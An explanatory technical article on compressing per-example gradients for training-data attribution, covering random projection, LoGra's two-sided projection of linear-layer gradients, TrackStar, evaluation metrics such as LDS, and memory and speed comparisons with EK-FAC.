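# Compressing Linear-Layer Gradients Through Their Outer-Product Structure for Training-Data Attribution

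## Why must per-example gradients be compressed at all?

Training-data attribution traces a machine-learning model's output back to the training examples that shaped it. An attribution method takes a trained model and one of its outputs, such as a classifier's label for a photograph or the probability that a language model gives to a sentence, and scores every training example. A high score means that the example pushed the model towards that output. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, trace the source of odd answers and choose data for later training runs. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, also considered using them to credit the people whose text went into a language model.

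A good score is usually one that matches how the output would have changed if the example had been missing from training. Retraining measures this directly, but few people have enough compute to do it. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reports the compute used by datamodels, an earlier method that trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits scores to their outputs. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, datamodels took 30,000 trained models and about 525,000 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, or about a year, for a fairly small image classifier. Gradient-based methods instead use an already trained model to estimate what retraining would have done.

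### The dot product and the influence score

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the examples. The per-example gradient is the gradient of the loss on a single example. It holds one number for each weight, which is how fast that loss would rise if the weight increased slightly. We write g_tr for the per-example gradient of a training example and g_te for that of the query, the output under study (the subscript stands for "test").

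Suppose that training takes one step on a single example. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure, moves the weights from w to w − η·g_tr, where η is a small step size. To first order, the query's loss changes by the dot product of g_te with the change in the weights, so that

drop in query loss ≈ η · (g_te · g_tr).

The step helped with the query if the dot product is positive and hurt if it is negative. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a method that uses this first-order approximation and adds up the dot products over all the steps that used a given training example. In the paper's test on a digit classifier with 240,000 weights, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978 over 100 test images.

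Replaying every step of a long training run is impractical, so the working version of TracIn sums over a handful of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, identifies relying on selected checkpoints as a possible source of inaccuracy. GradDot, the simplest method, takes the dot product at one checkpoint, normally the last. Garima and colleagues had cautioned against this, because gradients shrink towards the end of training and scores from the final model alone can be noisy.

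The influence score puts a matrix between the two gradients:

influence = g_teᵀ H⁻¹ g_tr.

The ᵀ turns g_te from a column into a row, so that the whole product is a single number. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to every pair of weights, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The curvature term is the inverse of H or an approximation to it. If one example is removed from the training set of a model whose weights minimize the training loss, the minimum shifts, and one step of Newton's method estimates the shift as proportional to H⁻¹ g_tr. The estimated shift is larger in directions where the remaining data constrain the weights less. The dot product with g_te then converts the shift in the weights into a change in the query's loss. With the identity matrix in place of H, the formula reduces to the plain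 dot product.

Dropping the curvature term hurts accuracy. When Park and colleagues removed it from their method on a two-class image task, the rank correlation between the method's predictions and actual retraining results fell from 0.499 to 0.056. The influence score assumes that training has reached a minimum, but Garima and colleagues point out that deep models rarely reach one precisely. They also object to leave-one-out scoring because, if the training set contains two copies of an example, deleting one probably changes nothing, and a score near zero would hide the fact that the pair mattered. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method approximates it.

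### Recomputing gradients or storing them

Both scores need one gradient for the query and one for every training example. The query's gradient takes a single forward and backward pass through the model. The difficulty is in the training gradients, which can be obtained in two ways.

The first way is to recompute the training gradients for each batch of queries. Choe and colleagues estimate that a pass over all the training data costs about as much as one epoch of training, often more than a million dollars at the scale of language-model pretraining. That might be acceptable once, but not every time somebody has a new question. The second way is to make the pass once, write the training gradients to disk, and read them back whenever a query arrives. Attribution then becomes a search for the stored vectors that have the largest inner product with the query's vector, a problem database engineers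 have worked on for years.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, using 232,585 training sequences of 512 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). EK-FAC, an influence method that recomputes full gradients, took 20 hours to answer 487 queries and kept only 2.1 GiB of curvature statistics on disk. LoGra, introduced by Choe and colleagues, answered the same queries from stored gradients in 211 seconds, roughly 340 times faster, but its store took up 575 GiB. Preparing that store took 37 minutes, against 7 hours for EK-FAC's statistics. LoGra was less accurate, with scores that agreed less well with retraining (0.312 against 0.394 for EK-FAC, on the same kind of correlation as above).

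LoGra's 575 GiB is the size after compression. A gradient has one number for every weight, so each example's raw gradient is as large as the model. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 32 GB per example at four bytes per number, the figure Choe and colleagues give, or 16 GB at half precision (two bytes). Even for GPT2-small, the raw gradients of those 232,585 sequences would fill about 58 terabytes at half precision. Li and colleagues ran attribution for a 7-billion-weight model over 2.2 million examples, whose raw gradients would fill about 31 petabytes.

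Besides taking up disk space, stored gradients are slow to read. Each query has to read the whole store, and in the LoRIF timings LoGra spent about 96% of its query time loading gradients, even in compressed form. Processor memory is also a limit. Four full gradients of the 8-billion-weight model at four bytes per number occupy 128 GB, close to the whole memory of the H200 graphics processor that Li and colleagues used, so a pass over the training set could handle only a few examples at a time. In the notation of *GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025), the store must shrink from n·p numbers to n·k, where n is the number of training examples, p is the number of weights, and k is the projected dimension, a much smaller number chosen by the user.

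### Dense random projection

The obvious way to shorten a gradient is to multiply it by a random matrix, as TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, does. TRAK fills a matrix P of k rows and p columns with independent random numbers from a normal distribution, then replaces each gradient g with the short vector Pg. It uses the same P for every training example and every query. This is dense projection, meaning that P has no structure and every entry of g contributes to every entry of Pg.

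Projecting gradients with a random matrix P preserves their dot products on average. The dot product of two projected gradients, (P g_te) · (P g_tr), equals g_teᵀ (PᵀP) g_tr, and if the entries of P have mean zero and variance 1/k, the average of PᵀP over all random draws is the identity matrix. Garima and colleagues already used random projection for TracIn, and noted that a larger projected dimension reduces the variation around that average.

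Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that a random projection of n vectors to k dimensions keeps every pairwise distance within a factor of 1 ± ε, with high probability, if k is at least some constant times log(n)/ε². The required k does not depend on the original dimension p. It grows by only half when n goes from a million examples to a billion, but quadruples when ε is halved. The projection also approximately preserves dot products, with an error proportional to the product of the two gradients' lengths, so the score for two long, nearly orthogonal gradients can be mostly noise.

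For the influence score, the curvature term has to shrink as well:

influence ≈ (P g_te)ᵀ (P H Pᵀ)⁻¹ (P g_tr).

The matrix to invert is now k × k instead of p × p. Hu and colleagues warn that the Johnson-Lindenstrauss result does not fully cover this case, because it concerns the gradients themselves, whereas the score first multiplies one of them by an inverse matrix. Whether projection preserves influence scores is therefore largely an empirical question. In one experiment in *TRAK*, on the two-class image task, agreement with retraining rose with k and then fell, which suggests that a more faithful projection does not always give better scores. Park and colleagues suspect that a small k acts as a regulariser by damping noise in the fitted scores. The best k increased as they averaged over more trained models.

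Their values of k ranged from 1,000 to 20,000. For their largest language model, with 300 million weights, they used k = 4,000, which shortens each gradient by a factor of 75,000. At four bytes per number, each gradient shrinks from 1.2 GB to 16 KB.

This makes the store small, but P itself is very large. Park and colleagues observe that a matrix of 300 million by 1,024 numbers already takes more than a terabyte. For 8 billion weights and a k of 4,000, Choe and colleagues put it at 128 terabytes. TRAK's software never stores P. It generates the entries with a pseudo-random number generator when it needs them, discards them, and regenerates the same ones for the next batch. On the hardware of Park and colleagues, this ran more than 200 times faster than building the matrix block by block.

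That avoids storing P but does not reduce the arithmetic. Each of the p gradient entries still takes part in k multiplications, about 32 trillion per example in the 8-billion-weight case. The work in the backward pass grows with p times the number of tokens, so when k is in the thousands and sequences have a few hundred tokens, compressing the gradient takes more computation than producing it. The full gradient must also be in memory before it can be compressed. According to Choe and colleagues, these compute and memory demands forced earlier projection methods to use small k and small batches, which hurt both accuracy and speed.

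Structured random matrices reduce the arithmetic. The fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform (FJLT) takes about (p + k)·log p operations per gradient instead of k·p and does not need a stored matrix. The sparse transform (SJLT) uses a matrix with only a few non-zero entries for each gradient entry, often just one, so its operation count scales with the number of non-zero gradient entries and hardly depends on k. Both require the full gradient, whereas LoGra uses the outer-product structure of a linear layer's gradient to project each factor before the full matrix is formed.

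### Measuring whether a ranking is right

All of these shortcuts change the scores, so the methods need a common test. The more convincing tests change the training data or the model and observe the result. Judging whether the top-ranked examples look relevant is useful only as a sanity check, according to Park and colleagues, because it is subjective and because two examples can look alike without one having influenced the model's behaviour on the other.

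The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues proposed, works on random subsets of the training set:

1. Draw m random subsets, each containing a fixed share of the data, usually half.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record its output on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction of the output.
4. Rank the subsets once by real output and once by predicted output, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

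The LDS is this correlation averaged over many queries. It equals 1 if the scores put the subsets in the right order and 0 if they carry no information about that order. The figures of 0.394 for EK-FAC and 0.312 for LoGra are LDS values, as are both figures in the fall from 0.499 to 0.056. Values this far below 1 are normal. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photos, Park and colleagues report 0.271 for TRAK, 0.199 for datamodels with 5,000 trained models, and 0.056 for TracIn.

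Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds give different outputs, and no attribution score can predict that difference. Most evaluations therefore train several models per subset and average their outputs. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets, and Li and colleagues did the same with GPT2-small, so this set-up requires 500 training runs. The same method gets a lower LDS with one model per subset, so LDS values from different set-ups are not directly comparable. Step 3 also assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects, which can be false when the group contains near-duplicates.

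Nobody retrains a 70-billion-weight model 500 times for a test, so at that scale attribution methods are evaluated with the tail-patch score instead. The score is the increase in the probability of the query's text after the trained model takes one more training step on the k examples that a method ranks highest for that query (this k is not the projected dimension). The original version, introduced with the attribution method TrackStar, used a separate step for each retrieved example and averaged the results. Li and colleagues put all the examples into a single step to save time. They also tuned the step size by hand for each model and used 8 examples for their 7-billion-weight model and 48 for the 70-billion one, so the scores can be used to compare methods on one model but not to compare models.

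On GPT2-small, where both tests are feasible, Li and colleagues found that tail-patch scores rose almost linearly with LDS across the gradient-based methods. RepSim, which ranks examples by the similarity of the model's internal representations, did not follow this trend. Li and colleagues suspect that the examples it retrieves are not those that produce the largest weight updates. The tail-patch test may favour gradient methods, because it takes a single gradient step, which is close to what the TracIn derivation predicts.

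The brittleness test comes from the datamodels work and evaluates only the top of the ranking. The version Choe and colleagues used removes the top-ranked training examples for a query, retrains the model several times with different random seeds, and measures how much the output changes. A larger change means the method found more influential examples. The removed examples depend on both the query and the method, so each combination needs its own retraining runs, whereas one set of LDS models can be used for every query and method.

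## How can a linear layer's gradient be projected on each side separately?

A linear layer computes y = Wx, where x is a vector of d_in input activations and W is a weight matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns. Nearly all the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, are in linear layers, so an efficient way to compress their gradients covers most of the model. The output gradient δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, so it has d_out numbers. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, produces δ for each layer as it works from the loss back towards the first layer.

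### The gradient as an outer product

The i-th output of the layer is y_i = W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + … , and the weight W_ij appears in no other output. If that weight grows by a tiny amount ε, y_i grows by ε·x_j, and the loss grows by δ_i·ε·x_j. This is the chain rule, and it gives

∂loss/∂W_ij = δ_i · x_j.

These entries form the matrix G = δxᵀ, the outer product of the two vectors, with one row for each entry of δ and one column for each entry of x. G has d_in·d_out entries, but the d_in + d_out entries of x and δ determine all of them. Every row is a multiple of xᵀ, so G has rank one.

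Attribution methods treat the gradient as one long vector. Column j of G is x_j·δ, so stacking the columns on top of each other gives x_1·δ, then x_2·δ, and so on. That is the Kronecker product:

vec(δxᵀ) = x ⊗ δ,

where vec means "stack the columns". In a transformer the layer processes one vector x_t for each token t, and the per-example gradient is the sum of x_t ⊗ δ_t over the tokens. The identities below hold for each term of that sum.

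Take two gradients, from inputs x and x′ with output gradients δ and δ′. Their dot product is the sum of δ_i·x_j·δ′_i·x′_j over all i and j, and this double sum splits into a sum over j times a sum over i:

(x ⊗ δ) · (x′ ⊗ δ′) = (x · x′)(δ · δ′).

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the left side takes 16.8 million multiplications and the right side takes 8,193. In 2020, Garima and colleagues ran TracIn on the last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and used the rank-one form to shrink that layer's gradients to vectors of 1,472 numbers.

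Projection splits in the same way. Let P_in be a matrix with k_in rows and d_in columns, and P_out one with k_out rows and d_out columns. The Kronecker product of two matrices, P_in ⊗ P_out, replaces each entry of P_in by that entry times a whole copy of P_out. The result has k_in·k_out rows and d_in·d_out columns, which is the right shape to project the flattened gradient. Each of its rows pairs one row a of P_in with one row b of P_out. Multiplied by the flattened gradient, that row gives the sum of a_j·b_i·x_j·δ_i, which factorizes into (a · x)(b · δ). Doing this for every pair of rows gives

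(P_in ⊗ P_out)(x ⊗ δ) = (P_in x) ⊗ (P_out δ).

Projecting the full gradient with the very large matrix P_in ⊗ P_out gives exactly the same result as projecting the input activations with the small matrix P_in and the output gradient with the small matrix P_out, then taking the Kronecker product of the two short vectors. In matrix form, the projection is P_out G P_inᵀ. It is called a "two-sided projection" because P_out acts on the rows of the gradient G and P_in acts on its columns.

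### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and there are two training examples. Let P_in be the single row (1, 1) and P_out the single row (1, −1). Then k_in = k_out = 1, and each example's gradient shrinks from four numbers to one. The matrix P_in ⊗ P_out is the single row (1, −1, 1, −1).

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Input activations x | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |
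| Output gradient δ | (3, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Rows of δxᵀ | (3, 6) and (−1, −2) | (2, 0) and (2, 0) |
| Flattened gradient x ⊗ δ | (3, −1, 6, −2) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| P_in x | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| P_out δ | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Projected gradient, (P_in x)(P_out δ) | 12 | 0 |

The dot product of the two flattened gradients is 3·2 + (−1)·2 + 6·0 + (−2)·0 = 4. Multiplying x · x′ = 2 by δ · δ′ = 3 − 1 = 2 also gives 4. Projecting the first flattened gradient, (3, −1, 6, −2), with the row (1, −1, 1, −1) gives 3 + 1 + 6 + 2 = 12, the same as the 3·4 from projecting x and δ separately.

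After projection, the dot product of the two examples is 12·0 = 0, although the true value is 4. A single random draw with k = 1 gives a very poor estimate, but the estimate is right on average. If every entry of P_in and P_out is +1 or −1 with equal probability, there are four distinct cases (flipping the sign of a whole row changes nothing), and their estimates of 24, 0, −8 and 0 average to 4. This holds in general because each of the two small projections, scaled like a dense one, preserves dot products on average, and because P_in and P_out are drawn separately, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. The spread around that average can differ from that of a dense projection, because the entries of P_in ⊗ P_out are not independent of one another.

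### LoGra step by step

LoGra applies the projection identity inside a normal forward and backward pass. Before starting, it fixes one pair of matrices P_in and P_out for each layer and keeps it throughout. The entries can be random or come from the principal components of the activations, and Choe and colleagues chose random ones for their language-model runs. For each training example, the method then works as follows:

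1. Run the example through the model. At each chosen layer, capture the input activations x_t of every token.
2. Multiply each x_t by P_in, which leaves k_in numbers per token.
3. Compute the loss and run the backward pass. At the same layers, capture the output gradient δ_t of every token.
4. Multiply each δ_t by P_out, which leaves k_out numbers per token.
5. Form the Kronecker product of the two short vectors for each token and add the results over the tokens. This gives k_in·k_out numbers for the layer.
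6. Write these numbers to disk, together with an identifier for the example.

LoGra accumulates the statistics for the curvature term from the projected gradients during the same pass over the data. Queries also go through steps 1 to 5.

The full gradient never appears in this list because backpropagation does not need it. At each layer, the backward pass computes Wᵀδ, the gradient with respect to the layer's input, and passes it to the previous layer. It also computes δxᵀ, the gradient with respect to the weights, so that the optimizer can update them. The backward pass needs only Wᵀδ to continue. Attribution updates no weights and would use δxᵀ only to compress it, so LoGra computes the compressed version directly. Both x and δ are already in memory, x from the forward pass and δ from the layer above.

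Choe and colleagues used k_in = k_out = 64 for language models. With these values, the projected gradient of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4,096 numbers per example instead of 16.8 million. The two projection matrices together have 524,288 entries, while a single dense matrix that projected the full gradient to the same size would have about 69 billion.

LoGra can also process a whole batch in one pass and still write one vector per example. Ordinary training adds the gradients of all the examples in a batch, after which they can't be separated, but the captured vectors x_t and δ_t are still separate for each example. If the batch loss is the sum of the examples' losses, as in the code that Choe and colleagues published, the δ_t of a token depends only on the loss of its own sequence.

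### The add-on layer

Capturing activations and gradients by hand takes some care in a large training codebase. Choe and colleagues found a way to make the automatic differentiation of an ordinary deep-learning framework do the work. They attach a small side branch to each linear layer, so that its output becomes

y = Wx + P_outᵀ B P_in x.

The branch consists of three matrices applied in sequence. The encoder P_in shortens the input from d_in numbers to k_in. The bottleneck B, a small matrix with k_out rows and k_in columns, starts at zero. The decoder P_outᵀ expands B's output from k_out numbers to d_out so that it can be added to the layer's normal output.

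When B is zero, the branch adds zero to y, so the model's outputs do not change. The backward pass does not change either, because the branch's contribution to the gradient sent to earlier layers is P_inᵀ Bᵀ P_out δ, which is also zero.

The gradient of the loss with respect to B, however, is not zero. B is itself a linear layer, so the outer-product rule applies to it. Its input is P_in x. The gradient with respect to its output is P_out δ, because passing δ backwards through the decoder P_outᵀ multiplies it by P_out. The gradient of B is therefore

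∂loss/∂B = (P_out δ)(P_in x)ᵀ,

which is the two-sided projection of G, entry for entry. In the worked example, B is a single number b. The branch takes the first example's input (1, 2), produces 3, multiplies it by b and adds (3b, −3b) to the output. With δ = (3, −1), the loss changes by 3·3b + (−1)·(−3b) = 12b to first order. The gradient with respect to b is 12, as in the table.

B is set to zero so that the branch leaves the model's outputs unchanged and x and δ come from the model under study. The formula for the gradient of B would hold for other values of B too, but x and δ would then belong to a slightly different model. Setting P_out to zero instead would also leave the outputs unchanged, but P_out δ would then be zero, and so would the projected gradient.

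This design closely resembles LoRA, a 2021 method that fine-tunes a large model efficiently by freezing W and training two thin matrices beside it, an encoder and a decoder. Choe and colleagues note that their add-on has the same architecture without the bottleneck, and the command that attaches it in their software is called add_lora. LoRA trains its thin matrices over many steps to change the model's behaviour, whereas LoGra keeps its encoder and decoder fixed and B at zero, and only computes the gradient that B would have received.

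LoRA's gradients also differ mathematically from LoGra's. LoRA usually starts with a random encoder A and a decoder D equal to zero. At that point the decoder's gradient is δ(Ax)ᵀ = GAᵀ, which is the full gradient G projected on the input side only, so it still has d_out rows. At rank 64 in the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, it has 262,144 numbers, compared with LoGra's 4,096. The attribution methods DataInf and LESS compute influence from the gradients of LoRA's own matrices, and Choe and colleagues object that this works only for models fine-tuned with LoRA. LoGra's branch can be added to any trained model, so it also applies to pretraining data.

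Choe and colleagues released the method in a software package, LogIX, which uses PyTorch hooks, functions that run during a chosen layer's forward and backward passes. A user adds a few lines around an existing training loop, and the hooks collect the per-example gradients of the bottlenecks. Training already computes gradients, so most of the code that trained a model can be reused to analyse it. Choe and colleagues say that earlier attribution software, including TRAK's, was largely incompatible with the tools people use to run large models across many processors.

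### What the identity covers

The outer-product form holds for any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. In a transformer, these layers apply the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention blocks and the matrices of the feed-forward (MLP) blocks. Some linear layers also add a bias vector to their output. Its gradient is δ, and appending a constant 1 to x lets the same formula cover it.

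The same method works for convolutions, the standard layers of image models, with a small change. A convolution slides a set of filters over an image and, at each position, multiplies the filter weights by the patch underneath. If x_t is the patch at position t, flattened into a vector, and δ_t is the output gradient at that position, the weight gradient is the sum of the outer products δ_t x_tᵀ over image positions instead of over tokens. A 3-by-3 filter over 64 input channels gives an x_t of 576 numbers. Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, with k_in = k_out = 128.

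Two-sided projection does not apply to normalisation layers, which rescale each entry of a vector by its own learned factor. The gradient of factor i is the i-th output gradient times the i-th normalised input, so the layer's gradient is an entry-by-entry product of two vectors rather than an outer product, and there is no matrix to project on two sides. Normalisation factors make up only about 266,000 of Llama3-8B's 8 billion weights, and their gradients could be stored or projected directly, though they may matter more than their number suggests.

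The identity also applies to token embeddings. An embedding table has one row of weights for each word-piece in the vocabulary, and looking up a row is the same as multiplying the table by a vector x that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so P_in x is one column of P_in. Attribution methods still tend to leave the table out.

The published experiments leave out more of the model than the mathematics requires. The simplified code that Choe and colleagues give for their language-model runs selects only the linear layers in the MLP blocks, so it skips the attention matrices. In Llama3-8B, which has 32 blocks with three such layers each, the selected layers hold about 70% of the weights. At 4,096 numbers per layer, each training sequence takes up 393,216 numbers on disk. Choe and colleagues cite research which found that influence computed on a subset of layers does not capture a training example's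 whole influence. They use this finding to criticize methods that cover only the last layer or the last few. A subset with 70% of the weights is clearly a milder case, but the criticism still applies to some degree.

### TrackStar's version

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used two-sided projection in TrackStar, which they ran over an 8-billion-parameter model's entire pretraining set of 365 million passages (160 billion tokens). For a gradient matrix G, they compute P_out G P_inᵀ, where each projection matrix has 64 rows and entries drawn from a normal distribution. They trace the technique to the TracIn paper by Garima and colleagues and describe LoGra's projection as equivalent to it. LoGra and TrackStar therefore share a projection method that is older than both. Choe and colleagues present LoGra as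 new, which seems most accurate for the way it avoids forming gradients in a large language model.

TrackStar covers more of the model with fewer numbers. Chang and colleagues use the gradients of all weights except the token embeddings. They join the gradient matrices of every four consecutive layers of the 32-layer model into one large matrix, keeping attention and MLP separate, and project each large matrix to 64 × 64. The 16 projected matrices hold 65,536 numbers per passage, a sixth as many as LoGra used on Llama3-8B. The index still took up 87 TB.

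Joining layers has a side effect that the algebra shows. Suppose four gradient matrices G_1 to G_4 stand side by side. P_in then splits into four slices, P_1 to P_4, and the projection of the group is

P_out G_1 P_1ᵀ + P_out G_2 P_2ᵀ + P_out G_3 P_3ᵀ + P_out G_4 P_4ᵀ.

Each of the four layers gets its own two-sided projection, but the results are summed into the same 4,096 numbers. The dot product of two passages therefore includes terms that compare different layers, such as layer 1 of the query with layer 3 of the training passage. These terms average to zero over the random draws because the layers' projections are independent, but they add noise in any one draw. LoGra avoids this noise by giving each layer its own 4,096 numbers, which requires more storage.

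TrackStar also divides each entry of the gradient by √V before projecting, where V is a running estimate of each weight's average squared gradient, taken from Adafactor, the optimizer that trained the model. The division is meant to keep a few weights with habitually large gradients from dominating the dot products. Chang and colleagues prefer to divide before projection because each weight then gets its own correction, whereas TRAK corrects only after the random matrix has mixed the weights together.

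Entry-by-entry division generally destroys the outer-product structure. The first gradient in the worked example has the rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2), each a multiple of (1, 2). If √V has the rows (1, 2) and (1, 1), the corrected gradient has the rows (3, 3) and (−1, −2), which are not multiples of each other, so no pair of vectors x and δ produces that matrix. Two-sided projection still works, because P_out G P_inᵀ is defined for any matrix G, but it requires building G first, so LoGra's shortcut no longer applies.

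Adafactor's normalization can be applied to each side separately. To save memory, Adafactor keeps only one running average per row and one per column of each large weight matrix, and reconstructs V from them as an outer product. Dividing δ_i·x_j by √V_ij then amounts to dividing δ_i by a row factor and x_j by a column factor, and both divisions can be done before each side is projected. This does not work with Adam, the more common optimizer, because it keeps a separate estimate for every weight.

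Skipping the division altogether probably loses little, judging by an experiment in which Chang and colleagues switched the parts of TrackStar on and off. They used each version to search 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for 5,415 simple facts, such as the country in which a college is located. They measured how high the first sentence stating the fact ranked (the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if that sentence always comes first) and computed the tail-patch score over the ten top-ranked sentences.

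| Version | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised gradients only | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| With division by √V | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| With curvature term (the version Chang and colleagues identify with LoGra) | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| With both | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| Full TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% |

Once the curvature term is in place, dividing by √V adds 0.005 to the rank measure and 0.02 points to the tail-patch score. Chang and colleagues suggest that these gains are small because V is itself a crude curvature term that keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, so the two corrections largely overlap. Full TrackStar gains its larger lead on the rank measure by mixing statistics from the queries into the curvature term, a step that operates on projected gradients and doesn't change the outer products. The experiment used only one model and one kind of question, short factual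 sentences.

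## How much memory and time does two-sided projection save?

For the same layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, projected to 64 × 64 numbers, the dense matrix needs 275 GB at four bytes per entry, more than three A100 graphics processors can hold. P_in and P_out together need 2 MB, about 131,000 times less.

Two-sided projection reduces arithmetic by a smaller factor than memory. Dense projection needs one multiplication per matrix entry, or 69 billion per training example. Two-sided projection needs 262,144 multiplications per token on each side and another 4,096 to combine the two short vectors. For a sequence of 512 tokens the total is 271 million, about 250 times fewer than for dense projection. The ratio falls as sequences get longer, because two-sided projection is repeated for every token while the dense matrix is applied once, to the gradient summed over the tokens. Two-sided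 projection still needs fewer multiplications at any sequence length, because building the full gradient for dense projection takes 16.8 million multiplications per token, 32 times as many as the whole two-sided projection.

### The general cost

For a layer with p weights, the dense matrix has p·k entries, and the two small matrices have k_in·d_in + k_out·d_out in total. If the layer is roughly square and k splits evenly between the sides, then d_in and d_out are about √p, k_in and k_out are about √k, and the sum is about 2√(pk). Choe and colleagues describe this as a reduction from O(nk) to O(√(nk)), where n is the number of weights. Doubling k doubles the size of the dense matrix but enlarges the small ones by only about 41%. *ATHENA* (2026), which presents a method for selecting robot training data, uses the same projection and reports the same reduction per layer.

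The formula applies to one layer at a time, because each layer needs its own pair of projection matrices. For the 8-billion-weight model whose dense matrix would fill 128 TB, Choe and colleagues report that LoGra's projection matrices take about 1 GB. Applying the formula to the whole model as if it were a single layer would give only 45 MB, which is too low. Adding up the layers of Llama3-8B gives about 450 MB for the MLP blocks and 670 MB with the attention matrices included, so 1 GB is the right order of magnitude.

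### LoGra and EK-FAC on Llama3-8B

Choe and colleagues measured these savings on Llama3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, with a random sample of 1 billion tokens from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. Using one A100 with 80 GB of memory, they compared LoGra with EK-FAC, the only earlier method they could run at this scale. They chose a size of 64 × 64 numbers for each MLP layer, which *Two For The Price Of One* (2026), a study of pruned models, calls LoGra's default setting.

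Both methods begin with a one-time logging phase. EK-FAC uses it to fit its curvature statistics in two stages, and LoGra uses it to build its store.

| Logging | Batch size | Tokens per second | GPU memory | Disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, fitting the curvature factors | 1 | 1,740 | 71 GB | 89 GB for both stages |
| EK-FAC, correcting the eigenvalues | 1 | 419 | 80 GB | |
| LoGra | 1 | 3,430 | 23 GB | 3.5 TB |
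| LoGra | 16 | 4,696 | 79 GB | 3.5 TB |

Processing one sequence at a time, LoGra is twice as fast as EK-FAC's faster stage and uses a third of the memory. EK-FAC's slower stage converts every full gradient to a new basis, which probably accounts for most of its running time. LoGra's lower memory use allows larger batches, but processing 16 sequences at a time is only 37% faster. At that rate, logging 1 billion tokens takes 59 hours.

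Scoring comes next and recurs with every new set of queries. The unit here is a pair of one training sequence and one query.

| Scoring | Training sequences per batch | Queries per batch | Pairs per second | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 4 | 4 | 12.2 | 75 GB |
| LoGra | 256 | 4 | 1,599.6 | 14 GB |
| LoGra | 256 | 256 | 79,003.9 | 15 GB |

The paper's reported fivefold reduction in GPU memory comes from this phase. EK-FAC recomputes the training gradients, so it must keep the model and its activations in memory along with several full gradients. LoGra doesn't need the model once it has the query gradients. Each projected gradient is about 1.6 MB, so going from 4 to 256 queries adds only about 1 GB.

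### Taking apart the 6,500-fold gain

The other headline figure is a 6,500-fold rise in throughput, which is 79,003.9 divided by 12.2. Choe and colleagues repeat both figures in the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. The two throughputs were measured with different numbers of queries per batch as well as different methods. With 4 queries per batch for both methods, LoGra is 131 times faster. The remaining factor of 49 comes from scoring 256 queries against each batch of gradients that LoGra reads from disk.

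Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU-hours to score 256 queries against the whole sample. Their estimate implies a sample of about 2 million training sequences of roughly 512 tokens. EK-FAC handles 4 queries at a time, so it would make 64 passes of about 177 GPU-hours each. LoGra reads its stored gradients once, which takes about 81 minutes for 4 queries and 105 minutes for 256.

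The factor of 131 is therefore the gain from storing training gradients instead of recomputing them. The factor of 49 comes mostly from batching queries, which EK-FAC can also do. Li and colleagues point out that the 2023 work applying EK-FAC to large language models stored query gradients as rank-32 factors, so more of them fit in memory and shared each pass over the training data. In the best case for EK-FAC, 256 queries would share one 177-hour pass without lengthening it, and LoGra's lead would shrink to a factor of about 100. Li and colleagues' GPT2-small comparison, with 487 queries, gave a lead of about 340. The model and hardware were different, but both results suggest that users who batch queries sensibly with either method should expect a gain in the hundreds.

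The headline speedup also leaves out the 59 hours of logging. With logging included, LoGra needs about 61 hours to answer its first 256 queries. EK-FAC needs 11,300 hours, not counting its own preparation, so LoGra is about 185 times faster. For a user who only ever runs 4 queries, the speedup is about threefold.

Two-sided projection makes the store practical to build. It doesn't make scoring faster than a dense projection to the same k would, because both produce vectors of the same length, which take equally long to read and compare. For one 512-token sequence, projecting the gradients of Llama3-8B's 96 MLP layers with dense matrices would take about 23 trillion multiplications. Two-sided projection takes 58 billion, less than 1% of the roughly 8 trillion in the forward and backward passes. If running time were proportional to the number of multiplications, logging with dense projection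 would take about four times as long, or about ten days instead of 59 hours.

That estimate assumes that the dense version can run. When Choe and colleagues tried TRAK and Arnoldi IF, another projection method, on models with more than a billion weights, both ran out of memory on an 80 GB A100, so the comparison has no measured time for dense projection. They attribute the failures to the size of the projection matrices, but they also say that TRAK avoids storing its matrix, so TRAK may have run out of memory because of the full gradient instead.

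### The price in disk space

LoGra's store for 1 billion tokens takes 3.5 TB, or about 3,500 bytes per token, compared with about four bytes per token for the text itself. Almost all of the store is projected gradients, since 2 million sequences with 393,216 four-byte numbers each come to about 3.1 TB. The store grows in proportion to the training data, while EK-FAC's 89 GB of statistics would stay the same size.

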